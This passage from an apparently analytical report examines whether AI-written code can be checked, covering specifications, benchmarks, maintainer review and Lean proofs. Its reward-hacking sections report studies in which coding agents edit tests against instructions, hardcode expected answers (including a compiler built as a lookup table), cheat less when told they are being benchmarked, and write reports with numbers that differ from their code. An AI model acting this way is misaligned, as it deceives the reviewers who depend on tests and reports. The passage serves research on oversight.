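App stores provide another measure of finished software, because they record what reaches the public and whether anyone uses it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four stores up to May 2026. In Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The long decline in new Google Play apps ended in early 2025, and a modest recovery followed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

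As the number of new apps rose, the total use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months stayed flat or fell. Use was measured by downloads or, for Apple, by ratings.

Newer figures for the App Store are similar, though they all come from estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, so they are not independent of one another. The number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025 (Tilley, *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it doubled to about 560,000 (Sellers, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, 2026), but downloads across the store rose by just 2% (Mendes, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, 2026).

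One explanation is that much of the new software is worth little because its makers don't check it. Making an app now takes much less skill, and TechSpot (2026) attributes the surge in apps mainly to people with little or no coding experience. They may publish an app that works on their own phone without testing it on other phones or improving it after users complain.

The other explanation is limited demand. People have limited time for apps, and they find new ones through search results and recommendations, which can feature only some of them. A calorie counter can work perfectly and still attract nobody because hundreds of others exist. Checking its code more carefully would not help. Demirer and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. An app store could test this by showing a random selection of new apps to more users. If people kept the new apps as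 often as comparable older ones, limited attention would be the likelier explanation.

The researchers also argue that new apps are not serving even small groups of users better. Over 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. But the total number of new apps was also growing quickly. The share that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from about 21% to 14%, so a 50% rise in new apps would keep the number reaching ten ratings the same. The App Store's growth by early 2026 was well above 50%. The number of new apps that find a small audience has therefore probably not fallen, and may have risen.

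Ratings and downloads also don't measure some of the value of software. A shop owner who builds a stock-keeping app for three employees may save hours a week, even though the app gets very few downloads or ratings. Software that companies write for internal use does not appear in these figures.

### If people could review more per hour

How much AI output a team can use depends on φ, the amount people can review per unit of time. Better models could raise φ by making fewer mistakes, splitting their work into changes that are easier to read, or explaining the purpose of each change. If φ doubled to four changes an hour in the earlier example, the team could use 20 changes a day without hiring anyone. But approving changes without reading them would also appear to raise φ, so the gain is real only if reviewers still catch as many faults as before.

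To use all 1,000 changes that its agents produce, the same team would have to review 200 an hour. Nobody can read that fast, so people would have to stop examining most changes individually. In the model's extreme case, φ is infinite, meaning that AI output needs no review. Usable output then equals *a*, and review is no longer scarce.

A smaller increase in φ could still raise output more than a huge increase in code. In the worked example, 741% more code raised the output of one stage by 26%, because human effort stayed the same. If code doubled and a higher φ also doubled what people's effort achieved at that stage, output would double. This need not reduce the demand for reviewers' time. If φ doubles, reviewers work the same hours if the company wants twice as many changes, and half as many if it wants no more changes than before.

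Demirer and colleagues found that gains grew as models improved. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, the effect on commits was stable for much of 2025 and rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. The study's developer data end in March 2026, so its estimates probably understate what current agents add to coding. The estimates do not show whether reviewing also became faster.

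If it does, the benefits may arrive suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can carry out in a row before a person checks the last result. A data analyst might let an AI find the data, analyse it and draft the report, and then check only the report. Adding a step to the chain requires no additional check, but it makes a failure somewhere along the way more likely.

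Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. A chain of five steps then succeeds about 59% of the time, so a company would probably want people to check the work along the way. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds about 95% of the time, and one check at the end may be enough. Small improvements in the agent may therefore change little until they allow the company to reorganise the work, after which it needs far fewer checks for the same output. But the remaining check may be harder, because the reviewer has to judge a finished product without having seen how it was made.

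## What it means for code to match what was asked for

A person who checks only an agent's finished work needs something to compare it with. The specification is the obvious choice, but it is only one of several things the code can fail to match.

### Three gaps

Verification looks for gaps between the specification and the code, such as code that lets the online shop's buyers cancel shipped orders. Validation looks for gaps between the specification and intent, such as the rule that let buyers cancel orders already packed in the warehouse.

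The last gap is between what people intend and what they would want once they saw the result. Suppose the cancel button works as the staff hoped, but after a week they notice that many buyers cancel only to correct a mistyped address and then order again. The staff would now rather have a button for changing the address. Reviewing the specification would probably not have helped, because the staff learned what they wanted by watching buyers use the first version.

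A machine can often check whether code matches its specification. Checking whether the specification matches what the shop wants takes someone who knows the shop, and even that person may need to see the feature in use before they can tell.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the whole distance between what a user means and what a program does. One of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or to drop every number that repeats (1, 3, 4). A typical AI model writes code for the first reading. The code looks right, and a reviewer who understands the request the same way will approve it.

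### A specification for sorting

Suppose the request is as simple as sorting a list of numbers, and the specification is "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

Adding "and contains exactly the input's items" fixes the specification, as long as repeated items count separately. Every list of numbers now has exactly one correct output. For the input 3, 1, 3, it is 1, 3, 3.

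A specification that only requires a program to put items in ascending order sets no limit on how long the program can take. A program that tried every possible order until it found the ascending one would satisfy the specification, but nobody would accept it. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so a computer that tried a billion of them per second could need 77 years.

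The specification also has no rule for ties, which matters when the shop sorts whole orders instead of bare numbers. If two orders both cost €20 and the staff sort by price, the specification allows either to come first. Staff who had already arranged the list by date probably expect the older order to stay first, but they may not realize they expect this until it doesn't happen.

Experts also miss the empty-list loophole. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and ruled out repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But it did not require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list satisfied it.

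An automated check exposed the mistake by changing a known correct answer to a wrong one and testing whether the specification rejected it. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct answer is [2, 3], but the faulty specification would also accept [2]. Someone still has to supply the correct answers, but most people find it easier to judge a concrete example than a line of logic.

### Why passing tests proves less

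A program that only stored the answers to a dozen sorting tests would pass all twelve. People rarely write such programs, so when a developer's code correctly sorts a dozen varied lists, it probably sorts others too. This inference is weaker when an agent has repeatedly revised its code until it passed those same tests.

Tests can also reject code that does what was asked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a standard set of coding tasks taken from real projects. The company used AI agents to investigate suspicious tasks, and five engineers independently reviewed each one. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

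The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. Some of these passes may be due to tests that check too little, and others to lucky guesses. Either way, they are poor evidence that the code matches the request.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of people who maintain the code. METR recruited four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests in which AI models had tried to fix 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of coding tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

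The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its patches. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. METR concludes that even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

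Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem, and the tests had missed these faults.

The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after comments, so the comparison understated what agents could do in that respect. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which worked in the agents' favor. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems, and it does not conclude that agents are incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

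The maintainers also turned down nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. Whether a change is accepted seems to depend partly on which maintainer reviews it, or when they review it.

Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has built a benchmark from criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the first version. The task was to create a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would have seen the same text either way. But if a developer later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the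 first line of each would go to the new place. A test of what the program prints today cannot detect this problem, because it appears only after such a change.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) has larger tasks than the first version and gives more weight to unstated requirements. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a good contributor would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A patch scores zero if it fails any mandatory criterion and otherwise earns points for each criterion it meets, so these scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Cognition published them in October, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The company has a commercial interest in the view that coding agents need more than a strong model.

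Maintainers can also approve code that doesn't do what was asked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes in which coding agents tried to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with these changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

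A test that passes both before and after a fix has not detected the problem. Teams can guard against such tests with little effort. Lu and colleagues run the agent's new tests on the original code and require them to fail.

An agent's tests can even make unneeded code harder to remove. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) identifies 2,717 unneeded changes in 6,724 agent-written patches. For 22.7% of those changes, removing the code made the agent's own tests fail. A reviewer who tries to trim such a patch sees a test fail and may conclude that the extra code was necessary.

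### Agents that satisfy tests and evade the task

"Reward hacking" is behaviour that earns a good score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it in coding by altering tests so that they contradict the task description, for instance by changing the expected answer to one calculation from 2 to 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to touch the tests. A program that follows the description fails the altered tests, so every pass is a case of cheating.

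GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic tasks involving several files, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set of short puzzles. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced success on ordinary tasks, because the models lost useful feedback.

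Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for the same problem in larger programs. They set agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, and gave them a written specification and a set of visible tests. Each visible test checked one feature. Hidden tests then combined the features, as real users would, without adding any requirement. The researchers measured:

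**gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed**

A program that follows the specification should pass about the same share of hidden tests as visible ones. In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the correct results for the visible test programs in advance, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The system controlling the agent chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

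Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping results could not use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues also count this as reward hacking, which stretches the term, since an agent that is not good enough at design would produce the same gap between visible and hidden test results. The cause matters less to a reviewer than the result, because the code passes every visible test in both cases.

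The largest gaps grew with the size of the program, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More visible tests helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it by 25 points for the compiler. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's best agents would probably do better than those tested, which ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

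In the latest measurements, AI agents vary widely in how often they deliberately cheat. The safety firm Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios, not all of them about coding, and repeated each variant five times. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. A company's choice of model can therefore change how distrustful its reviewers need to be.

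However, a low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of those tasks, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, while the previous version's rate hardly changed. Some of the agent's reports also gave numbers that differed from those in its code, so a reviewer who read only the report would have approved the wrong thing. peralice describes these results, from a couple of days' work, as very tentative. Cheating may also spread more where many agents work together, since *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that agents copy it from one another.

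If cheating continues to decline, reviewers will have fewer tricks to look for. But agents can also make mistakes without cheating, so reviewers will still have to find problems such as a database whose features don't work together or code that gets an unwritten refund rule wrong.

### More documents to read

Agents now also write the specifications, plans and documentation that are supposed to help people check the code. In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele describes how requirements, research notes, two levels of design, task lists and review reports can pile up after six months. These files form a second system beside the code, and they go out of date when the code changes and nobody updates them.

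Out-of-date documents are hard to spot because everything may look consistent. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) gives an example in which a developer changed a limit in an online shopping cart's design from 30 to 90 days. Every requirement was still linked to a test and every test still passed, but the tests were checking the old limit.

Each additional document can contradict any of the others. A specification, a set of tests and the code make three pairs to compare. Adding the original request, a design and a plan makes 15. Few teams would compare them all by hand, so a team that asks its agents for more documentation may leave more pairs unchecked.

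Eisele writes from experience, and there are still few good measurements of how long or how accurate AI-written documents are. The closest studies look at scenarios, which are short, structured descriptions of behaviour that a tool can run as tests. A scenario for the shop might be "Given an order that has not shipped, when the buyer cancels it, then the buyer receives a refund."

Zietsman (2026) argues that AI is making such specifications affordable, and cites a 2025 study in which Fonseca, Lima and Faria generated scenarios from tickets for BMW's phone app. About 93% of the scenarios were syntactically correct, and the practitioners surveyed reported saving time, often a full day's work per feature. In another 2025 study, Hassani and colleagues asked ten people to rate scenarios that AI models had written from food-safety regulations. Three-quarters of the completeness ratings were in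 the top category, but participants also noticed omissions and invented details.

Both studies provide better evidence of the time saved in writing than of the errors people miss in checking. Correct syntax means only that a tool can read the scenario, and a scenario that refunds an order already packed in the warehouse can have correct syntax. Ratings of completeness are also uncertain, since the experts who approved the empty-list specification would presumably have rated it highly. A more useful experiment would remove some requirements from AI-written specifications and measure how many omissions reviewers noticed and how long they took.

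### Writing the specification first

Despite these problems, several writers argue that people should put more effort into specifications and less into reading code. In Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026), Eisele points out that a vague prompt saves less work than it seems to, because the developer then has to review the output, explain what was wrong, rerun the tests and find the next problem, perhaps several times. In the original version of the article, O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development*, Eisele adds that once the desired behaviour is stable, a specification that a computer can run often takes less work than another round of review.

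A written rule also gives the checker information that the code does not contain. Zietsman planted a mistake in a medical records program that made it break a rule about which diagnosis codes may come first. Four AI reviewers each examined the code five times without the rule, and none noticed the mistake. A scenario that stated the rule caught it at once. This is more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because Zietsman knew where the mistake was and wrote the scenario to find it. But a human reviewer who had never worked with medical records would probably have missed it too.

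Lahiri wants AI to help turn what users mean into specifications that a machine can check, which need not be complete. A system called TiCoder, for example, generates several versions of a program and looks for an input for which they produce different results. It then shows the user a possible result and asks whether it is right, so the user doesn't have to read any code. For the request to remove duplicates, it could ask whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every version that keeps one copy of each number.

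In an experiment, 15 professional developers judged 84% of AI-written code correctly with TiCoder and 40% without it. The programs were small benchmark exercises, and the method takes a lot of computation for large ones because it needs many alternative versions. It also cannot flag a behavior that all the versions share. For example, if every version refunds orders that the warehouse has packed, TiCoder will not prompt the developer to check whether it should.

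The main objection is that a complete specification may be as long and as hard to check as the code. The blog Haskell for all argues that a document precise enough for an agent to reliably build working software from it has to be code or something very close to it. Its example is the specification of a project called Symphony, which looks like program code in places.

How much reading a specification saves depends on the software. Sorting has a short specification because one can describe a sorted list without explaining how to produce it, and fast sorting programs are much longer than the two conditions that specify sorting. But if the shop's cancellation policy has separate rules for gift cards, pre-orders and orders sent in several parcels, both the specification and the code need a clause for each rule. Much business software consists of such rules, and a full specification of it may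 save little reading.

A specification can still change who is able to do the checking. Someone from the warehouse can judge whether a plain-language rule about packed boxes is right, but probably can't judge the code. A specification also saves work when it lasts longer than the code. If an agent rewrites the shop's ordering system five times, people can check the rules once, as long as something else reliably checks each new version against them. People still have to judge the specification itself, since, as Lahiri notes, only the user can finally decide whether it is correct. The work moves from people who can read code towards people who know the business, and a company may be short of those as well.

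There is little evidence that the approach works in practice. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) presents a method in which people and AI develop and criticise a design through several phases before any code exists. Moreira says the experience so far shows "applicability, not effectiveness", because nobody ran a comparable project without the method. An experiment on twelve projects found that the method never rechecked early design decisions against the finished system, so a team could approve a careful design and receive a system that doesn't match it.

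Writing everything down first is also a poor way to discover what people will want once they see the result. The shop's staff would not have asked for a change-of-address button no matter how long they spent on the specification. An agent can now build a rough version in an afternoon for a few buyers to try. Much of that code may be worth throwing away, but the staff can add what they learn from it to the specification for the version they keep.

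## Whether machine-checked proofs remove the need for human checking

Once the shop's staff have settled the rules, something has to check each new version of the code against them. Tests check the code only on inputs somebody chose, while formal verification covers every input with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. If AI can produce such proofs for ordinary software, people may no longer need to read the code, which would greatly weaken the premise that no machine check can cheaply replace human checking.

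### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. To verify a sorting program, someone first writes a formal statement, such as "for every list of numbers, the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the input's items". A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program satisfies this statement.

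Suppose the program starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, each in its proper place. The proof must first show that an empty list is in order, then that inserting a number in its proper place keeps an ordered list in order and adds only that number. These two steps cover lists of every length, because the program builds each one by repeating the same insertion. If the code dropped repeated numbers, the second step would be false and nobody could complete the proof.

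A small program called the kernel checks that every step in a proof follows from the rules of logic and from the definition of the program. De Moura says a kernel is a few thousand lines long, which is short enough for people to audit completely. The kernel rejects invalid proofs wherever they come from, so an AI can submit fifty wrong proofs before a right one without causing harm. Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the code and the proof, and read only the statement being proved and the definitions it relies on, such as that of "ascending order".

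An agent can still cheat by weakening the statement it has to prove, adding an axiom (an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof), or using Lean's "sorry" command, which stands in for a missing proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that blocks all three. The system fixes the statement in advance and rejects any proof that contains "sorry" or an unapproved axiom.

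### The falling cost of proofs

Few companies have used formal verification, because writing the proofs took so long. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code had, as of 2009, taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of code. Kleppmann reasons that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost.

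Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs so cheap that developers will stop looking at AI-written code, just as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces. De Moura argues that cheap proofs would also speed up development, because a company could skip months of testing and qualification.

In July 2026 a programmer used AI models to write machine-checked proofs about a decompressor for Zstandard, a compression format. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several models could prove four properties of a central table, including that every entry leads to a valid next entry, in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

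AI now rarely fails to prove or disprove statements about small programs. VERINA is a set of 189 short programming tasks with formal specifications, and the best result in the 2025 paper that introduced it was 4.9%. Ganguly and colleagues' system, which runs many copies of Claude Fable 5 in parallel, proved or disproved the statement in all 189. Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test from programs in Rust, an ordinary programming language, which they translated into Lean. Proofs about such programs must also handle details such as numbers growing too large for the space reserved for them. With half an hour for each statement, the system proved 52.7% of 2,000. The rest may be false, or true but too hard to prove in that time.

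Whole projects are harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the specifications for 43 software projects and 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs for each. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. In the others, it usually failed to find facts that many of the proofs depended on. Sometimes agents replaced a fast algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. The specifications allowed this because they set no limit on running time, but a company might not want the slower code.

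The largest recent example is a proof of xv6, a complete operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they produced it with Claude Code in 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, they verified about 33 lines of code per person-day, compared with two for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 for every line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Nobody has to read the xv6 proof, because the proof assistant's kernel checks it.

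The two researchers still designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They also had to decide what to prove. One of their theorems covers a user who types "echo hello world" and allows the system to print only "hello world" or certain error messages. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran xv6 and saw that it does produce output. The proof also doesn't rule out one program spying on another's data.

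### What the lean-zip project proved

The zlib library compresses data in a huge number of programs. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had AI rewrite it in Lean as a library called lean-zip. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions with Claude Code. De Moura describes the human guidance as minimal. The AI first wrote a readable version and ran it against zlib's existing tests. It then proved this theorem:

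**For all data smaller than one gigabyte, and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.**

The AI chose the gigabyte limit because it made the proof easier, and the limit has no practical meaning. Proving a similar property used to be a research project. Senjak (2018) did so in a doctoral thesis for DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib uses, and believed this was the first such proof.

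The theorem that De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, sums up as having "proved the code correct" shows only that decompressing data compressed by lean-zip returns the original. A program whose compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. A decompressor that crashed on every file made by another program could satisfy it too.

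The project also proved the same round-trip theorem for DEFLATE on its own and for gzip, a common file format built on it. Other proofs cover the coding scheme that gives frequent symbols shorter codes, and the checksum that detects damaged data. De Moura describes continuing work on a faster version and on a proof that it behaves exactly like the readable one. These theorems rule out many more mistakes, but the round-trip ones don't limit the size of the compressed file. Even a program that follows the DEFLATE format exactly can store data uncompressed.

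Adding "the output is smaller than the input" to the specification would not solve the problem, because no lossless compressor can shrink every file. There are 65,536 possible two-byte files but only 257 shorter ones, counting the empty file. If every two-byte file became shorter, at least two would become the same file, and the decompressor could not restore both. Users want a program that shrinks the files they actually have, so someone has to choose typical files and measure how much the program shrinks them. Running zlib's tests also gives evidence that lean-zip works with real data, which the round-trip theorem does not provide.

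Some choices remain even where a written standard exists. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* lists situations that the standard leaves open. Anyone who turns the standard into a formal specification has to decide what should happen in each.

### A bug hunt outside the proofs

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger describes using a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see that the code had proofs and give up. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or deliberately damaged inputs. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two serious faults that the proofs did not cover.

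One fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory. It calculates this total as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2^64 − 1. If a file's stated size is 2^64 − 1 bytes, adding 24 gives 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and reading in the file's data overwrites the memory beyond them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works, so they could not reveal the fault.

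The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. It didn't check the size recorded in an archive, so a tiny file could make it request more memory than the computer had and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this code. A person deciding what to verify might have put it first, since it reads files from untrusted sources.

The clean result for the rest of the code is impressive, but it is probably due in large part to the language, Lean. The home page of the original C version, zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists fixes for two memory errors, one of which could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Lean prevents many memory errors in any program, with or without a round-trip theorem, and the agent in the bug hunt praised Lean's type system for this. The hunt also looked mostly for crashes and memory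 errors, which the theorem does not rule out.

### How well AI writes specifications

If people write the statements and AI does the rest, the main danger is a wrong statement. A specification can be too weak, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfied, or so strong that it rejects correct results. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI writes correct specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. In one simplified example, a program must find the first place where 20 appears in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that requires each number to be larger than the one before is too strong because it rejects this list.

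The researchers made the specifications executable and ran them on known right and wrong answers and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. An AI asked to judge the specifications without running them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

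Those models are no longer the newest, and training helps a lot. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for specifications that passed such tests. The share of problems on which it succeeded at least once in four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, which was higher than for any leading model they tested.

Specifications that passed the automatic checks could still be wrong. The researchers had used AI to build their own set of problems, and each had passed both tests and AI judges. When experts reviewed 300 of them, they found errors in 21. Each problem includes two versions of its specification, one that is easy to reason about and one that a computer can run, with a proof that they agree. In nine of the 300 problems, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof could not expose it.

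*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a faulty specification can get a perfect score. Most specifications have the form "for every valid input, the output is right". The researchers wrote one that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its definition of a valid input excluded every input the program had to handle. If a specification counts no input as valid, every program satisfies it, including one that does nothing. The researchers built this example by hand to expose a weakness in the scoring, so it does not show how often AI makes the mistake. Of the specifications that GPT-5.6 wrote for VERINA from a simple prompt, 85.2% were well-formed Lean, which means only that Lean could read them.

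Contest problems also describe the task far more completely than most people at work do. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could fix the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified. Its patches passed the tests for 85.0% of the issues. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the accepted human fix, and the pass rate fell to 58.2%. Requiring the agent to write a formal specification and prove its code against it did not improve its test results, but it passed on about 95% of the issues when the researchers supplied a correct specification.

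Part of this gain came from knowing which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. The AI that wrote the supplied specifications also had access to the correct fix and the hidden tests, which no specification writer at a company would have. The 95% therefore shows how much a very good specification could help, but not whether people could write one for each issue.

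AI auditors judged only 56% of the agent's own specifications good enough. Most of the faulty ones described some of the required behaviour correctly but omitted the rest. An agent might, for example, specify exactly how a shop refunds card payments but leave out gift cards. Its proof would still be valid, but customers who paid with gift cards might get nothing back.

### When few people read the statements

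A project outside software shows what may happen when proofs can be produced faster than people can read the statements they prove. For *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) had AI translate research papers on economics and computation into Lean. By July 2026 the library contained 20 complete papers, four partial ones and 986,391 lines of Lean. Every complete paper compiles, so Lean has checked that the results follow from the stated definitions and assumptions. Lean does not check whether the formal statements match those in the papers, and translation errors were the most common problem found in the project.

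Garg designed the library so that people would have little to read. Each paper has a short file with only its main statements and definitions, and a web page shows these beside the original text. But Garg says the page has "only been sparsely used" by people to check the translations. AI does most of that checking. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Garg warns that these models may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the Lean code, because they belong to the same family.

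Even the short files can be hard to check. If a statement claims that a function is convex, a reader can compare it with the paper in seconds, but someone also has to check that the library defines "convex" correctly. Garg gives the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, and admits being unable to tell whether it matches the usual meaning. Most of the intended users know even less Lean. The proofs themselves were affordable, since the first 13 papers and about five more under way would have cost roughly $16,000 at normal prices.

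### What remains for people to check

Proofs can take over much of verification but none of validation, because a proof takes requirements such as the shop's cancellation rule as given. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes the verifier as checking the answer while people check the question. People also have to decide which parts of a system need proofs and which assumptions about the rest they can accept. The ZIP parser, for example, crashed because nobody had included it in the proofs.

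Compression, encryption and operating systems are good candidates for proofs because their specifications are often short and stable and their bugs can harm millions of people. De Moura reports that Amazon has verified Cedar, its language for access rules, and that Microsoft is verifying its encryption library. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, has joined Signal in a project to verify the messaging service's protocol and code.

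The shop's ordering system is a poorer candidate for proof because it has many rules that keep changing. But the shop could still prove one thing, that no order is ever refunded more than the buyer paid. That statement fits on one line, and it would hold for every combination of gift cards, discounts and repeated clicks, as long as the payment company's system behaves as the proof assumes.

Reading such statements requires some of the expertise that reading code does. To make this easier, De Moura suggests that a developer write a slow, simple program that is obviously correct, have AI write a fast one, and require a proof that both always give the same result. People then review the simple program rather than formal logic, which far fewer developers can read. This works well for calculating a refund, but less well when nobody can write a simple version, or when the simple version contains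 the same wrong rule as the fast one.

AI could take over some of the work on specifications too. The improvement from 14.3% to 84.3% came from training on problems with known right and wrong answers, and more such data would probably help on real projects. An AI can also find gaps by trying to prove a rule and failing. But it cannot learn a preference from training if nobody at the shop has expressed or even formed it. Miranda doubts that people can outsource knowing what they want, but is unsure whether machines could learn to ask the right questions. An agent with access to the warehouse's records might notice that staff pack boxes hours before the courier scans them and ask whether buyers should still be able to cancel, but someone at the shop would have to answer.

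## Whether AI reviewers can do the checking instead

A proof requires a formal statement of what the code should do, and few companies will write one for most of their code. An AI reviewer needs only what a human reviewer gets: the change, the surrounding code and perhaps the original request. If AI reviewers can approve changes safely, a company can buy as much review as it wants, even if few people are good at reviewing.

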